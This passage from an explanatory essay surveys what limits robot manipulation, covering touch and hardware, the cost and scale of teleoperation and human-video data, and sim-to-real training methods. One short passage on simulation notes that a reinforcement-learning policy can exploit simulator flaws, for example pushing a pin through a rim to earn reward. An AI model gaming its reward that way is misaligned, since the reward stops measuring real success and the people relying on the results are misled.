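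Brooks argues that machine learning succeeded with speech, images and text only because engineers had already worked out how to record each one so that the important information survived. Speech recognition, for instance, builds on decades of telephone engineering that established which parts of a sound people need in order to understand it. No such technology exists for recording what a fingertip feels, storing it and playing it back to somebody else. Brooks therefore thinks that companies training humanoids on videos of people's hands are collecting the wrong data. He also thinks the humanoids are learning the wrong thing, because a policy only reacts to what it senses, whereas people seem to follow a plan and use touch to adjust it.

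To show how much touch matters, Brooks describes an experiment from Roland Johansson's laboratory in Sweden. A woman takes a match from a box and lights it in seven seconds. After an anaesthetic numbs her fingertips, she drops matches, fumbles, and takes about four times as long, which is at the low end of the delays seen with remote operators. In this one case, losing fingertip touch slowed her down but didn't stop her from lighting the match, though she could still feel forces through her muscles and the rest of her fingers. A reader made a related objection in the comments, citing a woman born without a sense of touch who holds a job. Brooks replied that she works as a law clerk and could not do most factory or nursing jobs, and that people need touch to find the right object in a bag without looking. That seems correct, and it limits what vision alone can achieve.

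Brooks's argument supports the hardware explanation less than its title suggests. If robots fail because their policies learn the wrong thing, automated researchers might fix that, since choosing what a network should learn is ordinary machine-learning research. Brooks also told another reader that he objects to training with ordinary cameras alone, not to robots with other sensors. He has a commercial interest, which he doesn't hide. His company builds wheeled warehouse robots, and investors have asked him why he isn't building humanoids.

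### Keys and peanut butter without touch

Benjie Holson, a colleague of Brooks at his company, offered a test of the argument in September 2025. He published fifteen chores as a "Humanoid Olympics", with bronze, silver and gold tasks in five categories. He wrote in IEEE Spectrum that robots would need new techniques to become truly general-purpose, and he chose the chores to push beyond existing ones. At the time, he listed the lack of touch and of force feedback at the wrists among the limits of training by demonstration, and guessed that robots trained this way were precise to 1–3 cm.

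Three months later, Physical Intelligence's *Moravec's Paradox and the Robot Olympics* (2025) showed robots with simple two-finger grippers using a key, spreading peanut butter, washing a greasy pan and turning a sock inside out. The company fine-tuned its general model, π0.6, on each task, usually with less than nine hours of new data. The resulting policies succeeded in 52% of attempts on average. A model given the same training but no earlier robot data never succeeded. The robots and grippers already existed, so the improvement came from data and training.

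The robots had no force sensors, Holson explains in the Scientific American interview *He built the ultimate test for humanoid robots*. Cameras near the fingers can see rubber pads deform and a knife bend as it presses on the bread, and the policy learns to judge force from these images. Operators had first done each task hundreds of times through the same grippers, so these chores had also passed the teleoperation test. Holson had thought that peanut butter would require force feedback and that keys and socks would require many-fingered hands. He admitted he was wrong about both, according to Robots and Startups' *Pi wins humanoid olympics then Figure drops new Helix 02 brain*.

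These results are strong evidence against the idea that fine work generally requires human-like touch. Better software would not have helped with two of the tasks, though. Physical Intelligence's gripper was too wide to fit inside the sleeve of a dress shirt, and it could not peel an orange without a metal tool, which the rules prohibited. The company ran the tests itself, and a 52% success rate is far below what households would tolerate.

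Holson now thinks useful home robots are at least six years away, where he used to say fifteen. His newer challenges, in General Robots' *Benjie's Humanoid Olympics*, include catching an egg thrown from three feet away, which needs a fast arm as well as a good policy. Other companies are building better hands. The start-up Genesis AI says its model lets a robot play the piano at a human level and sort four objects with one hand, according to The Robot Report. These are the company's own demonstrations, and Brooks has warned that human-like hands tend to do badly outside the filmed task.

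### Bad bodies or bad brains?

People who have read the same evidence disagree about what it means for the next decade. In *How Long Until AI Doesn't Need Humans?*, published in the magazine Asterisk, Ajeya Cotra and Timothy B. Lee debated when AI systems could keep themselves running without people, which would require robots for mining, building and repairs. Cotra, of the AI evaluation organisation METR, thinks this is more likely than not within ten years. Lee, a journalist who has long covered self-driving cars, puts the chance at less than 10% within twenty years.

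Cotra leans towards thinking that humanoids are not very useful today because of bad brains rather than bad bodies. She compares them with self-driving cars, where she thinks the car itself was never the main problem. Lee says that humanoids' hands are much less sophisticated than human ones, and that their bodies use too much energy, break too often and cost too much to repair. He imagines a robot that has to go back to the factory after a week because its elbow motor has worn down, whereas a human body works for decades and heals its own cuts.

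Lee and Cotra disagree less about hands than their predicted dates suggest. Lee grants that cheap, reliable robots with poor hands could still do most tasks, perhaps after people redesigned machines with bigger knobs. Cotra says she would want to learn more about the physical limits, and asks whether somebody could build a great hand for $100 million or whether nobody knows how. Neither cites a measurement that would settle the question. Teleoperation supports Cotra on many everyday tasks, but it doesn't address Lee's worry about wear and repair, which matters more to him. He points to Starship's sidewalk delivery robots, simple boxes on wheels that worked well six years earlier and still aren't everywhere. He isn't sure why, but suspects upkeep and thin profits.

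This is also why they would watch for different things. Cotra wants a graph of how robot hands improve, along with progress in general-purpose robot software. Lee would change his mind if the number of humanoids rose quickly while they became cheaper and easier to repair. He expects specialised robots to do 95% to 99% of many jobs and people to do the rest, which could continue for a long time even if learning algorithms became excellent.

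### What holds robots back at each level

For a single task, software is mostly what holds robots back. Engineers can choose a job that suits the gripper or buy a different gripper, as factories have done for decades. The remaining problem is reliability, which changes in training alone can improve. When Physical Intelligence added data from the laundry-robot company Weave to a model's pretraining, the robots missed 42% fewer grasps and needed half as many human interventions. Durability affects the cost of such a robot, but a factory can replace worn fingers on a schedule.

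At the many-tasks level, software is still the tighter limit. Policies often fail at jobs that people do well when operating the same robot hands, as with the gears, and they do worse in unfamiliar places. The hardware limit is some way above present performance. Two of Holson's fifteen chores were impossible for Physical Intelligence's gripper, which suggests that a robot with simple hands could do most household chores but not all. This evidence covers only one list and one gripper, and the hardware limit could be lower because of speed if the robots turn out to cause part of the operators' delay.

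Hardware also limits robots when manual work is considered as a whole. None of the teleoperation results comes close to matching a plumber's or a nurse's work, which can require reaching where no camera can see, gripping hard while moving the fingers precisely, and doing this for years. Current robot hands don't combine these abilities, and the evidence that they soon will is thin. Aschenbrenner's remark that hardware is nearly solved is therefore reasonable for many separate tasks but premature for the automation of all human labour. Developing new hands would take repeated rounds of building and breaking prototypes. The few years of delay he allows might be enough for that, but a few months would not be.

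## How much robot data is needed, and can people supply it by remote control?

People can use remote control to make today's robots do many jobs that trained policies still fail at. One remedy is to record far more operators and train policies on the recordings, much as chatbot developers trained models on text from the internet. Whether this could work depends on how much data a general-purpose policy needs, which nobody knows, and how fast people can produce it.

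### Text and robot data in the same unit

Developers measure text in tokens (words or pieces of words) and robot data in episodes, so comparing them requires a common unit, such as hours of a person's time. Meta trained its Llama language model on 15 trillion tokens, according to the Stanford Emerging Technology Review. Someone reading five tokens a second, or about 225 words a minute, would need roughly 830 million hours (95,000 years of nonstop reading) to read them all.

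Robot datasets are tiny by comparison. *HumanScale* (Ma, Bi and colleagues, 2026) lists the lengths of the best-known ones. For DROID, 50 people steered robot arms in 564 settings over a year and recorded 350 hours. Open X-Embodiment, which pools 60 existing datasets, has between 2,000 and 3,000 hours. The Chinese robot maker AgiBot recorded 2,976 hours with 100 robots. Physical Intelligence had more than 10,000 hours from its own robots when it built its model π0, but it keeps them private. The most generous count of all public robot data is about 20,000 hours.

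The totals have grown much larger since late 2025 because companies started recording people instead of robots. *GEN-0 / Embodied Foundation Models That Scale with Physical Interaction*, from the robotics start-up Generalist, reported 270,000 hours from thousands of homes, warehouses and workplaces, with more than 10,000 hours added each week. By April 2026 Generalist had over half a million hours. It said its pretraining data contained no robot recordings and came from people wearing cheap recording devices while they worked. In August its competitor Dyna Robotics (2026) announced a model pretrained on more than a million hours of first-person video.

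| Dataset | What it records | Hours | Llama's text is larger by a factor of |
|---|---|---|---|
| DROID (2024) | Robots under remote control | 350 | 2.4 million |
| Open X-Embodiment (2023) | Robots under remote control | 2,000–3,000 | about 330,000 |
| AgiBot World (2025) | Robots under remote control | 2,976 | 280,000 |
| Physical Intelligence, π0 (2024) | Robots under remote control | over 10,000 | 83,000 |
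| Generalist, GEN-0 (2025) | People wearing devices | 270,000 | 3,100 |
| Generalist, GEN-1 (2026) | People wearing devices | over 500,000 | 1,700 |
| Dyna Robotics, DYNA-2 (2026) | First-person video of people | over 1 million | 830 |

The last three totals are company claims that nobody outside has checked. The amount of movement recorded per hour also varies. Ma and colleagues counted about 45,000 separate movement sequences in 100 hours of human video but only 8,000 in 100 hours of robot data, because the arms move slowly and are often idle. Potter (2026) writes in *How to Train Your Robot* that, as he understands it, only a fraction of the teleoperation data people collect is useful for training.

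### Goldberg's 100,000 years

The best-known estimate of the shortfall comes from Ken Goldberg, a roboticist at the University of California, Berkeley. *Closing the 100,000 Year “Data Gap” in Robotics* (Goldberg, 2025) estimates that a person would need about 100,000 years to read or view the text and images used to train a large vision-language model, close to the figure for Llama's text. The largest teleoperation dataset reported at the time held about one year of data, which many operators working in parallel had recorded in a little under a year. At that rate, Goldberg wrote, a robot trained on a ChatGPT-sized dataset would be available in 100,000 years.

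Goldberg doesn't expect the wait to be that long. He accepts that large models trained on enough data will eventually produce general-purpose robots. He uses the number to argue that companies need a faster way to collect that data. His calculation assumes that robots need as much data as chatbots, that an hour of reading is worth an hour of movement, that only recordings from robots count, and that collection never speeds up.

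The last of these is the weakest. A hundred thousand years of robot time is about 876 million robot-hours, which 10,000 robots running day and night would record in ten years and a million robots in about five weeks. The five million industrial robots already at work could record that much in a week, but their work is so repetitive that the data would be nearly useless for this purpose. Goldberg notes that their owners also save little of it.

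A useful robot model may also not need as much data as the latest chatbots. GPT-3, OpenAI's 2020 language model, was already good enough for some commercial work, such as writing advertisements. Potter puts its training data at about 300 billion tokens, which would take 17 million hours, or 1,900 years, to read at the same speed. That is only 17 times as long as Dyna's million hours of video. A VLA also learns what a mug is from its pretraining on text and images, so it doesn't need robot data for that. However, a robot may have to be more reliable than GPT-3 was before anyone can use it, because dropping a mug does more damage than writing a clumsy sentence in an advertisement.

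Nobody knows how to convert an amount of text into an equivalent amount of movement data. An hour of reading covers about 18,000 tokens, while an hour of video at 30 frames a second has 108,000 images. Most neighbouring images are almost identical, so the video may teach less than the number of images suggests. Goldberg's figure is therefore best treated as a rough indication of scale. Roboticists also disagree about what follows from it. According to The Robot Report, a companion article in *Science Robotics* summarised the dispute between those who want to collect more data and those who would rather rely on conventional engineering.

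### What a million hours of remote control would cost

Robots can work day and night, but a full-time operator works 2,000 hours a year. Recording 876 million hours would take about 440,000 operators one year, and recording a million hours would take 500.

Reliable wage figures for this work are hard to find. In an estimate for an AgiBot data-collection site with 200 operators, the blog Live in the Future assumes $6 an hour in China and $30 in the United States, but both rates are guesses. If every paid hour produced an hour of data, a million hours would cost $6 million in Chinese wages or $30 million in American ones. Equipment would add about $4.5 million. Ma and colleagues put a low-cost two-armed station at about $20,000, and about 230 stations could collect the data in a year if each ran 17 hours a day for 260 days, as the blog assumes for AgiBot's site.

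An hour of paid work yields less than an hour of data, however. The blogger says the AgiBot site makes about 40,000 recordings a day, which works out to 51 cents in wages per recording in China and $2.55 at American rates. The recordings in AgiBot's public dataset average about 11 seconds. If the site's recordings are equally short, a million hours of data would take about 340 million recordings and cost about $170 million in wages in China or $860 million in the United States. These figures may be double the true cost, because the blogger counts all 200 operators as working the full 17 hours, and they probably work in shifts.

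A large AI company could afford a million hours of remote control even on the higher estimate. Matching the amount of text Llama was trained on would cost about $5 billion on the most favourable assumptions and about $710 billion on the least favourable, and most of that range is more than anyone is likely to spend on recordings. If robots need hundreds of millions of hours, people probably won't supply them by remote control.

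### Variety matters more than repetition

The amount of data needed also depends on what the data contains. A team from Tsinghua University and two Shanghai institutes measured this in *Data Scaling Laws in Imitation Learning for Robotic Manipulation* (2024). They recorded over 40,000 demonstrations with hand-held grippers, which a person can carry around without a robot, and trained policies on them by behaviour cloning. They tested the policies in more than 15,000 attempts on real robots.

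They mostly used two tasks: pouring water from a bottle into a mug, and setting a computer mouse the right way round on its pad. For each task they made 120 demonstrations with each of 32 objects in one place. They repeated this with one object in 32 places, and again with 32 pairs, each combining a new place with a new object. They then trained policies on subsets of the data, doubling the number of objects, places or pairs from 1 up to 32 and varying how many of the 120 demonstrations they used for each. They always tested the policies on objects or places absent from the training data, and awarded points for each step of the task, with a perfect score of 1.

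Eight training objects were enough for scores above 0.8 on new objects, and 32 brought them above 0.9. New places were harder than new objects. Extra demonstrations of the same thing soon stopped helping. With 32 pairs, scores levelled off at about 1,600 demonstrations, or 50 per pair. The team described the gains from variety with a power law,

$$1 - S \approx \beta N^{-\alpha}$$

where $S$ is the average score, $N$ is the number of different objects, places or pairs in the training data, and $\alpha$ and $\beta$ are positive numbers fitted to the results. They found no clear power law for the number of demonstrations once the objects and places were fixed. For the pin-inserting arm, this suggests that 50 demonstrations in each of 32 workshops, with a different pin in each, would teach far more than 1,600 on one bench.

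The method also worked on two new tasks. Four people recorded enough data for both in one afternoon, without using a robot. The resulting policies folded towels in 87.5% of attempts and unplugged chargers in 90%, in eight places that were not in the training data. This is encouraging for learning single tasks.

Very high reliability seems to need far more data. For the mouse, the team measured a score of about 0.93 with 32 pairs and predicted from the fitted curve that 0.99 would take 1,191. These two points imply an $\alpha$ of roughly 0.5, so halving the shortfall from a perfect score would take nearly four times as many pairs, and a score of 0.999 would need somewhere near 100,000 pairs for one simple task. This extrapolation is very uncertain, because each curve rests on only six points and the team didn't test its prediction. Recording the demonstrations would take less time than getting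 into 1,191 different rooms. At the pace of that afternoon, four people could record the 60,000 demonstrations needed for a score of 0.99 in about 19 afternoons.

The team also didn't study how a policy learns new tasks, which they thought would require data from thousands of tasks. This matters most for the many-tasks level and for manual work.

### Scaling with recordings of people

The larger experiments of 2026 cover many tasks at once, and most use video from cameras that people wear on their heads. The video contains no robot commands, so software estimates where the hands are in each frame and translates their movements into robot hand movements for the model to predict.

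Zheng, Niu and colleagues (2026), in *EgoScale*, used this method to train VLAs at Nvidia on 1,000 to 20,000 hours of video. They measured how well each model predicted hand and wrist movements in videos that they had left out of the training data, and fitted

$$L = 0.024 - 0.003\,\ln(D)$$

where $L$ is the average squared error and $D$ the amount of video. They define $D$ as the number of hours, but $L$ would then turn negative at about 3,000 hours, which is impossible for a squared error. They probably meant thousands of hours. In that case the error falls from 0.024 at 1,000 hours to 0.015 at 20,000, and every doubling of the data removes about 0.002. The line fits their five models almost perfectly. It can't continue indefinitely, since it would reach zero at three million hours.

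The gains carried over to robots. Zheng and colleagues fine-tuned each model on five tasks that included sorting cards, unscrewing bottle caps and moving liquid with a syringe, usually with 100 teleoperated demonstrations per task. The average completion score, which gives credit for partial success, rose from 0.30 with 1,000 hours of video to 0.71 with 20,000.

Adding a small, carefully matched dataset helped further. Zheng and colleagues recorded people and robots doing the same 344 table-top tasks with the same camera positions, collecting about 50 hours of human data and only 4 hours of robot data. A model also trained on this data folded a shirt with 88% success after one robot demonstration and 100 human demonstrations of the task. On a bottle-cap task, it succeeded 55% of the time. Models trained without the large video dataset, or without the matched one, failed at both tasks.

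Ma and colleagues pretrained the same model on either 5,000 hours of human video or 5,000 hours of robot data, then fine-tuned both versions on the same 1,500 robot demonstrations. On the 15 tasks in those demonstrations, the prediction errors were similar, at 0.0067 with human video and 0.0071 with robot data. On 25 other tasks, the error was lower with human video (0.0204) than with robot data (0.0254). More human video consistently reduced errors on these unfamiliar tasks, but more robot data did not. Ma and colleagues attribute this to the robot data being less varied, since it came from a limited set of laboratory scenes.

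The comparison has two weaknesses. Matching by hours favours human video, which contains more movements per hour. The tests on physical robots also compared the video-trained model only with one that had no such pretraining. On objects new to both, the video-trained model succeeded in 90% of attempts and the other in 0%. The abstract presents these success rates as if they showed an advantage over robot data, but nobody tested the robot-trained version on a robot.

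The error on unfamiliar tasks also fell slowly with more human video, from 0.0234 at 100 hours to 0.0204 at 5,000. If it kept falling by the same amount with each doubling of hours, halving it would take about three billion hours. Some of the error is probably unavoidable, because people do the same job in different ways and no model can predict which way they will choose. A small drop in error may therefore come with a large rise in success.

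Researchers disagree about how reliably prediction error indicates robot performance. Zheng and colleagues found that theirs closely tracked what the robots could do. The Tsinghua team, which worked with single-task policies, found that prediction error often didn't match performance on real robots, so it scored attempts by hand. *EgoStudy* (2026) criticises reporting one overall error, which doesn't show whether the gains persist when the policy controls a robot. *Open-HumanWAM* (2026) instead measures success on robots, and its controlled comparisons suggest that the variety of the human data matters as well as the number of hours, which fits the older result for single tasks.

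### What the companies report

Generalist reports that its models' error after fine-tuning falls as a power law, $(D_c/D)^{\alpha}$, where $D$ is the amount of pretraining data and $D_c$ and $\alpha$ depend on the task. It gives no value for $\alpha$, so outsiders can't work out how much data a given level of reliability would require. It also found that a model with a billion parameters (adjustable numbers in the network) stopped improving early, while models with six or seven billion kept improving with more data. This may be why earlier researchers, with smaller models, saw less benefit from large datasets. Generalist, too, says that quality and diversity matter more than volume.

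The robot time needed for each new task seems to be falling. GEN-0 got its best results, with success rates up to 99% in some cases, using more than 550 hours of task-specific data. Five months later, GEN-1 reached 99% on several tasks with about one robot-hour each, where GEN-0 averaged 64% and the same kind of model without pretraining averaged 19%. GEN-1 packed blocks 1,800 times in a row, which is strong evidence of reliability, at least in that set-up. It also folded 86 T-shirts in a row, but this is weaker evidence, because a robot that fails 3% of the time would do that about once in 14 tries. Generalist acknowledges that some tasks it attempted didn't reach 99%, and that others would need still higher rates to be useful.

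In August 2026 the company went further with GEN-1.5, which can attempt a new task after seeing a single demonstration of 3 to 12 seconds, with no further training. *Il robot impara gesti osservando per pochi secondi* (Bai, 2026) reports that it succeeded in 59% of attempts on average over ten tasks. Ten small training updates on five minutes of data per task raised this to 83%. The tasks were brief actions such as opening zips and lids, and Generalist itself calls the performance modest, according to Assodigitale's *Generalist AI presenta GEN-1.5, il modello robotico che impara da una dimostrazione* (2026).

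Dyna Robotics says that more video pretraining alone raised success on high-precision manufacturing tasks from 20% to between 80% and 90%, with the same robot data. At one customer's site, the new model passed 87% of the time and its predecessor 46%. Dyna claims to have found no plateau as it adds video, and it wants to reach 10 million hours. Its press release doesn't give the number of attempts used to calculate these rates. The predecessor also had a different design, so comparing the two models doesn't isolate the effect of the data.

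### How far recordings of people can go

YouTube alone holds about 35,000 years of video, but in 2025 Goldberg doubted that video would help much, because he thought recovering precise three-dimensional finger movements from flat images was too hard for the foreseeable future. Results since then suggest that precision matters less than he expected, at least in pretraining. Zheng and colleagues' models learned a good deal from noisy estimates of hand positions, and a few hours of accurate robot data helped correct the remaining errors. Brooks's objection to training on videos of hands has held up better, since a camera on someone's head doesn't record how hard the fingers press.

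Hand-held grippers give cleaner data than video. The device records its own path, so nobody has to estimate the movement from images, and the person works with the same kind of fingers as the robot. About 90% of the Tsinghua team's demonstrations were usable. The tracking software can fail in places with few visible features, such as near plain walls, and a two-fingered gripper can't record what five fingers do. People also have to make a separate effort to collect data with a gripper, whereas a camera can film work they would be doing anyway.

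This makes filming workers the cheapest source by far. The Egocentric-100K dataset contains about 100,000 hours of video from 14,228 factory workers wearing camera glasses, or about seven hours each. If 440,000 workers wore such glasses for a full working year, they would match Goldberg's 100,000 years. A large company or a government could organise this if the workers agreed, and much of the remaining cost would be in filtering the video and protecting people's privacy. The filming would still take most of a year, and better algorithms or faster chips wouldn't shorten it much.

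### Robots that learn from their own work

Goldberg prefers to let working robots collect the data. Companies would start with jobs where the task and place stay the same but the objects vary. To make the robots reliable, they would use learned parts alongside what he calls good old-fashioned engineering, with separate modules for geometry, motion planning and control. The robots would record everything while doing paid work. Their makers would use the recordings to improve them and to teach related skills, which would bring in more customers and put more robots to work. Engineers call this cycle a data flywheel.

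His main examples are Waymo's taxis and the parcel-sorting machines of Ambi Robotics, a company he co-founded, so he has a commercial interest in the argument. Ambi's machines sorted more than 100 million parcels in four years and recorded 22 years of data, far more than the largest teleoperation dataset he knew of. They still drop a parcel a few times an hour, and a person then helps remotely. Ambi used the data to move from sorting parcels to stacking them. Physical Intelligence's gains from Weave's laundry data also support his argument.

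The Tsinghua results suggest a limit, however. Twenty-two years of parcel data cover many different parcels but only a few kinds of places and actions, so the later years probably add less than the early ones. Robots in commercial use produce varied data only if customers buy them for varied work, and customers won't do that until the robots are good at it. Waymo and Ambi avoided this problem by starting with a narrow job and paying people to step in when the machine got stuck. A home robot that needed help with half its chores would be much harder to sell.

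A large fleet of general-purpose robots would soon collect enough data. About 200,000 robots would record 876 million hours in a year if each worked 4,400 hours. The million robots a month in *AI 2027* would pass that amount within weeks of leaving the factory. But this data would come too late to train the first robots. In the scenario, factories and people would have to supply enough data for useful robots during 2028, and the fleet could then provide the data for the rest of manual work in 2029.

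### What better algorithms could replace

Some of the shortage is an algorithms problem, as Aschenbrenner says. Zheng and colleagues trained models on the same video to predict wrist movements alone, wrists and fingertips, or wrists and all the finger joints. Predicting only wrist movements led to poor results on every task, and predicting all the joints gave the most consistent results, so a better choice of what to predict improved performance without more data. Generalist says that in some tests GEN-1 matched GEN-0 with a tenth of the task-specific data, but GEN-1 also had more pretraining data, so it is hard to say how much of the gain came from better methods. An automated researcher could try thousands of such choices on existing recordings without using a robot, at least as long as prediction error remains a reasonable guide to how well the robot will perform.

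A 30-year-old has been awake for about 175,000 hours, a third of the length of Generalist's dataset, and can learn most manual jobs, so learning algorithms have plenty of room to improve. But people also feel every contact, act instead of just watching, and start with a body and brain that evolved for handling things. An algorithm that learned as efficiently as a person might therefore still need a kind of data that today's large datasets lack. Recording it would take sensors on hands or robots in many workplaces, which software research alone can't provide.

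The robot-hours needed for training may be the smallest part of the problem. If one robot-hour per task were enough, as Generalist reports for its best cases, 10,000 tasks would need 10,000 robot-hours, which 100 robots could finish in about four days. Testing whether a policy succeeds 99.9% of the time takes 25 robot-hours, so testing all 10,000 tasks would occupy the same 100 robots for more than three months, even if every policy passed on the first try, unless a simulator or a learned world model could replace most of the attempts.

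## How much can robots learn in simulation?

A physics simulator is a program that calculates how objects move and collide. It could replace a physical robot arm in both training and testing, and Aschenbrenner's optimism about robots depends heavily on this. Simulated pins don't have to be reset by hand, simulated grippers don't wear out, and developers can add robots by renting more chips.

### How a simulator trains a policy

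For the pin task, an engineer gives the simulator the shapes, masses, joints and friction of the arm, gripper, pin and plate. The simulator then advances time in tiny steps. At each step it checks which objects touch, computes the forces from motors, gravity and contacts, and updates every position and speed. Every few steps, the policy receives simulated sensor readings and outputs a command. When an attempt ends, the simulator puts the pin back by changing a few numbers in memory.

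Most of the speed comes from running many copies at once. Rudin, Hoeller and colleagues (2021), in *Learning to Walk in Minutes Using Massively Parallel Deep Reinforcement Learning*, trained a four-legged robot called ANYmal to cross slopes, stairs and obstacles on a single graphics chip (GPU). The chip simulated 4,096 copies of the robot, each of which received a command every 0.02 seconds. After every 24 commands, RL updated the policy that all the copies shared, and training took 1,500 updates:

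$$4096 \times 24 \times 0.02\ \text{s} \times 1500 \approx 2.9\ \text{million s} \approx 820\ \text{robot-hours}$$

This took less than 20 minutes, so the chip produced experience about 2,500 times faster than one real robot could. Each copy practised for 12 minutes of simulated time. Earlier walking policies for four-legged robots took 12 to 120 hours to train. In *MuJoCo Playground* (2025), a free toolkit built on a widely used simulator, most tasks take minutes to train on one GPU.

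Simulating a robot that handles objects and sees through cameras takes much longer. *MolmoB0T* (2026), from the Allen Institute for AI, used about 6,500 GPU-hours to simulate 5,704 robot-hours of arms moving objects and opening drawers and doors, so each GPU produced slightly less than an hour of robot data per hour. The GPUs spent about half their time setting up scenes. The team also discarded failed attempts, which were about one in five for the easiest task and three in four for the hardest.

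It still cost only $2 to $5 per robot-hour. At that price, a simulated dataset as long as the text used to train Llama would cost roughly $1.7 billion to $4.2 billion, less than the lowest estimate for recording one that long by remote control. A large company could afford that, but the comparison is fair only if a simulated hour teaches a robot as much as a real one.

### Where simulation and reality differ

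Aljalbout, Xing and colleagues (2025), in *The Reality Gap in Robotics*, a survey of the field, measure the sim-to-real gap of a policy $\pi$ as

$$G(\pi) = \left| J_{\text{sim}}(\pi) - J_{\text{real}}(\pi) \right|$$

where $J$ is the expected total reward, in the simulator and on the physical robot respectively. They distinguish this loss of performance from the differences between the simulator and the world that cause it. No simulator is exact, but a policy that tolerates the differences can still have a small gap.

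Some of the differences are in appearance. Simulated cameras often leave out lens flare and other distortions, and simulated rooms tend to be tidy, so a policy that finds the pin in clean images may lose it in glare. Others are in dynamics, meaning how the robot and objects move. Most simulators treat motors as responding instantly, but real motors lag, and they weaken as the battery drains. Contact is also part of dynamics, but it causes enough trouble in manipulation to deserve separate treatment. Simulators also leave some things out entirely. If nobody has modelled a wet cloth hanging over a tap, the policy can't practise moving it.

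RL can make this worse because it reinforces whatever earns reward, including behavior that exploits the simulator's mistakes. Many simulators let solid objects overlap slightly to keep the calculation stable. A policy could learn to seat the pin by pressing it a little way through the rim, which would earn reward in simulation but make a real pin jam.

### Training on many simulators at once

The most common remedy is domain randomisation. The engineer varies the simulator's settings from one attempt to the next, so that the real world is, with luck, just another variation. If $\xi$ stands for one set of settings (friction, masses, lighting, delays) and $p(\xi)$ for the distribution from which the engineer draws them, training looks for the policy with the highest average return:

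$$\max_\theta\ \mathbb{E}_{\xi \sim p(\xi)}\left[ J_\xi(\pi_\theta) \right]$$

Suppose the gripper must lift a steel pin weighing 10 newtons, about a kilogram. Two fingers that each press with force $F$ can hold it if $2\mu F \geq 10$, where $\mu$ is the friction coefficient between finger and pin. A successful lift earns 1 point, and every newton of grip force subtracts 0.01 because squeezing wears out the finger pads.

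| Force per finger | Return if friction is always 0.5 | Average return if friction is 0.25, 0.5 or 1, equally often |
|---|---|---|
| 5 N | −0.05 | 0.28 |
| 10 N | 0.90 | 0.57 |
| 20 N | 0.80 | 0.80 |

If friction is always 0.5 in the simulator, the policy learns to grip a pin with 10 N. On the real bench, a film of oil might lower friction to 0.3, the grip would need 17 N, and the pin would slip. Randomising friction in the simulator teaches the policy to grip with 20 N, which holds the oily pin but squeezes a dry one harder than necessary. The real friction also has to lie within the simulated range, since even 20 N fails if friction is 0.2. An extremely wide range doesn't solve this. At a friction of 0.05, the grip would need 100 N, and the penalty for that much force would cancel the whole reward, so the best policy would drop those pins.

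### Measuring and adapting

An engineer can also measure the real settings, which roboticists call system identification. To measure friction, the engineer can tilt a plate of the finger material until the pin starts to slide. If it slides at 27 degrees, the friction coefficient is about 0.5, the tangent of that angle. For a whole robot, engineers usually record the real machine's commands and movements, replay the commands in the simulator, and adjust the settings until the simulated movements match.

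This fails when the simulator's equations are wrong, because then no setting gives the right movement. A common fix is to train a small neural network on real recordings to correct the simulator's output. Rudin and colleagues did something similar for ANYmal, whose motors contain springs and are hard to model. They used a neural network to calculate the motor forces.

Another approach is for the policy to estimate the settings while it runs. In rapid motor adaptation, which Aljalbout and colleagues describe, the policy trains in simulation with information that a real robot lacks, such as the true friction. A second network learns to estimate this information from the robot's recent movements, and the real robot uses the estimate. The gripper could then start at 10 N, detect the pin slipping, and press harder only when needed.

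### OpenAI's Rubik's cube hand

The best-known early test of these ideas is a five-fingered robot hand that OpenAI trained entirely in simulation to solve a Rubik's cube (Akkaya, Andrychowicz and colleagues, 2019, *Solving Rubik's Cube with a Robot Hand*). Ordinary software worked out which faces to turn, and the policy learned to flip the cube and turn a face without dropping it.

The team had spent months tuning randomisation ranges by hand in earlier work, so this time they automated it. Training began with one simulator setting, based on measurements of the real hand. The software widened a range when the policy did well at its edge and narrowed it when the policy did badly. By the end, gravity varied between 6 and 14 metres per second squared (the real value is 9.8) and the cube's mass between 36 and 158 grams. The policy had practised for about 13,000 simulated years over several months,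 on 64 GPUs and 920 machines with 32 processor cores each.

On the real hand, the team ran ten attempts at a sequence of 43 flips and turns, which is as hard as solving a thoroughly scrambled cube. The best policy finished the sequence twice and got at least halfway six times. A policy with hand-picked ranges never got halfway, but it had also trained for only two weeks, on a quarter of the computing power. The best result also relied on sensors inside the cube that reported the angle of each face. When the system had to read the angles from camera images, it got halfway only twice and never finished.

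Randomisation mattered even more for vision. A separate network estimated the cube's position from camera images. Without randomised lighting, colours and textures, its average error was 3 mm on simulated images and 69 mm on real ones. With randomisation, the error on real images was 6.5 mm.

The policy had a form of memory and seems to have used it to adapt. In 10,000 simulated trials, its first flip took about 1.6 seconds longer than later ones, which took about 4 seconds each. When the team erased the memory partway through, the policy slowed down and then recovered. A small network trained to read the memory predicted with more than 80% accuracy whether the cube was larger or smaller than average, although nobody had trained the policy to store the cube's size.

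The project showed that difficult hand movements can transfer from simulation to a real robot, but learning to handle one object took 13,000 simulated years, or about 114 million hours. A person learns to handle a cube in minutes. This inefficiency matters less if simulation keeps getting cheaper, but the hours would add up quickly over thousands of tasks.

### Mixing simulated and real data

Developers can also train one policy on simulated and real demonstrations together, which they call co-training. The objective is a weighted sum of the two imitation losses,

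$$\mathcal{L} = \alpha\,\mathcal{L}_{\text{sim}} + (1-\alpha)\,\mathcal{L}_{\text{real}}$$

where $\alpha$ is the share of simulated examples. The experiments in *Sim-and-Real Co-Training* (2025) worked best with $\alpha$ at 99%. A higher share made things worse, and at 99.9% success had fallen from 95% to 60%. A few real examples were evidently very valuable, even among so many simulated ones. The amount of simulated data also mattered: when the team cut it from 10,000 demonstrations to 500, success on one task of moving objects from a counter to a sink fell from 67% to 53%. Leaving the simulated camera out of line with the real one cost about as much, lowering success on that task to 56%.

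Other groups have found similar gains. In *Getting Out and Getting Back* (2026), a policy trained on 100 real demonstrations succeeded 52% of the time, and adding about 1,500 simulated ones raised this to 86%. Most of the improvement came in conditions that the real demonstrations didn't cover. In *Variable-Friction In-Hand Manipulation for Arbitrary Objects via Diffusion-Based Imitation Learning* (2025), a robot hand moved five objects with 32% success after training on simulated data alone, 54% on real data alone, and 71% on both.

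Real data doesn't always help, though. *Zero-HLM* (2026) tested humanoid robots on three long tasks that required both moving around and handling objects. Policies trained only in simulation succeeded more often on average than policies trained on real demonstrations, and training on both didn't always beat simulation alone. The team attributes this to the remaining differences between simulated and real images.

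If 100 real demonstrations per task are enough, and each takes 30 seconds including the reset, a new task needs about 50 minutes of robot data. That is close to the hour per task that Generalist reports after pretraining on recordings of people, so simulation and human recordings may be alternative ways to reduce the robot data needed to about an hour per task. Nobody seems to have compared them on the same tasks.

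### Walking transfers well

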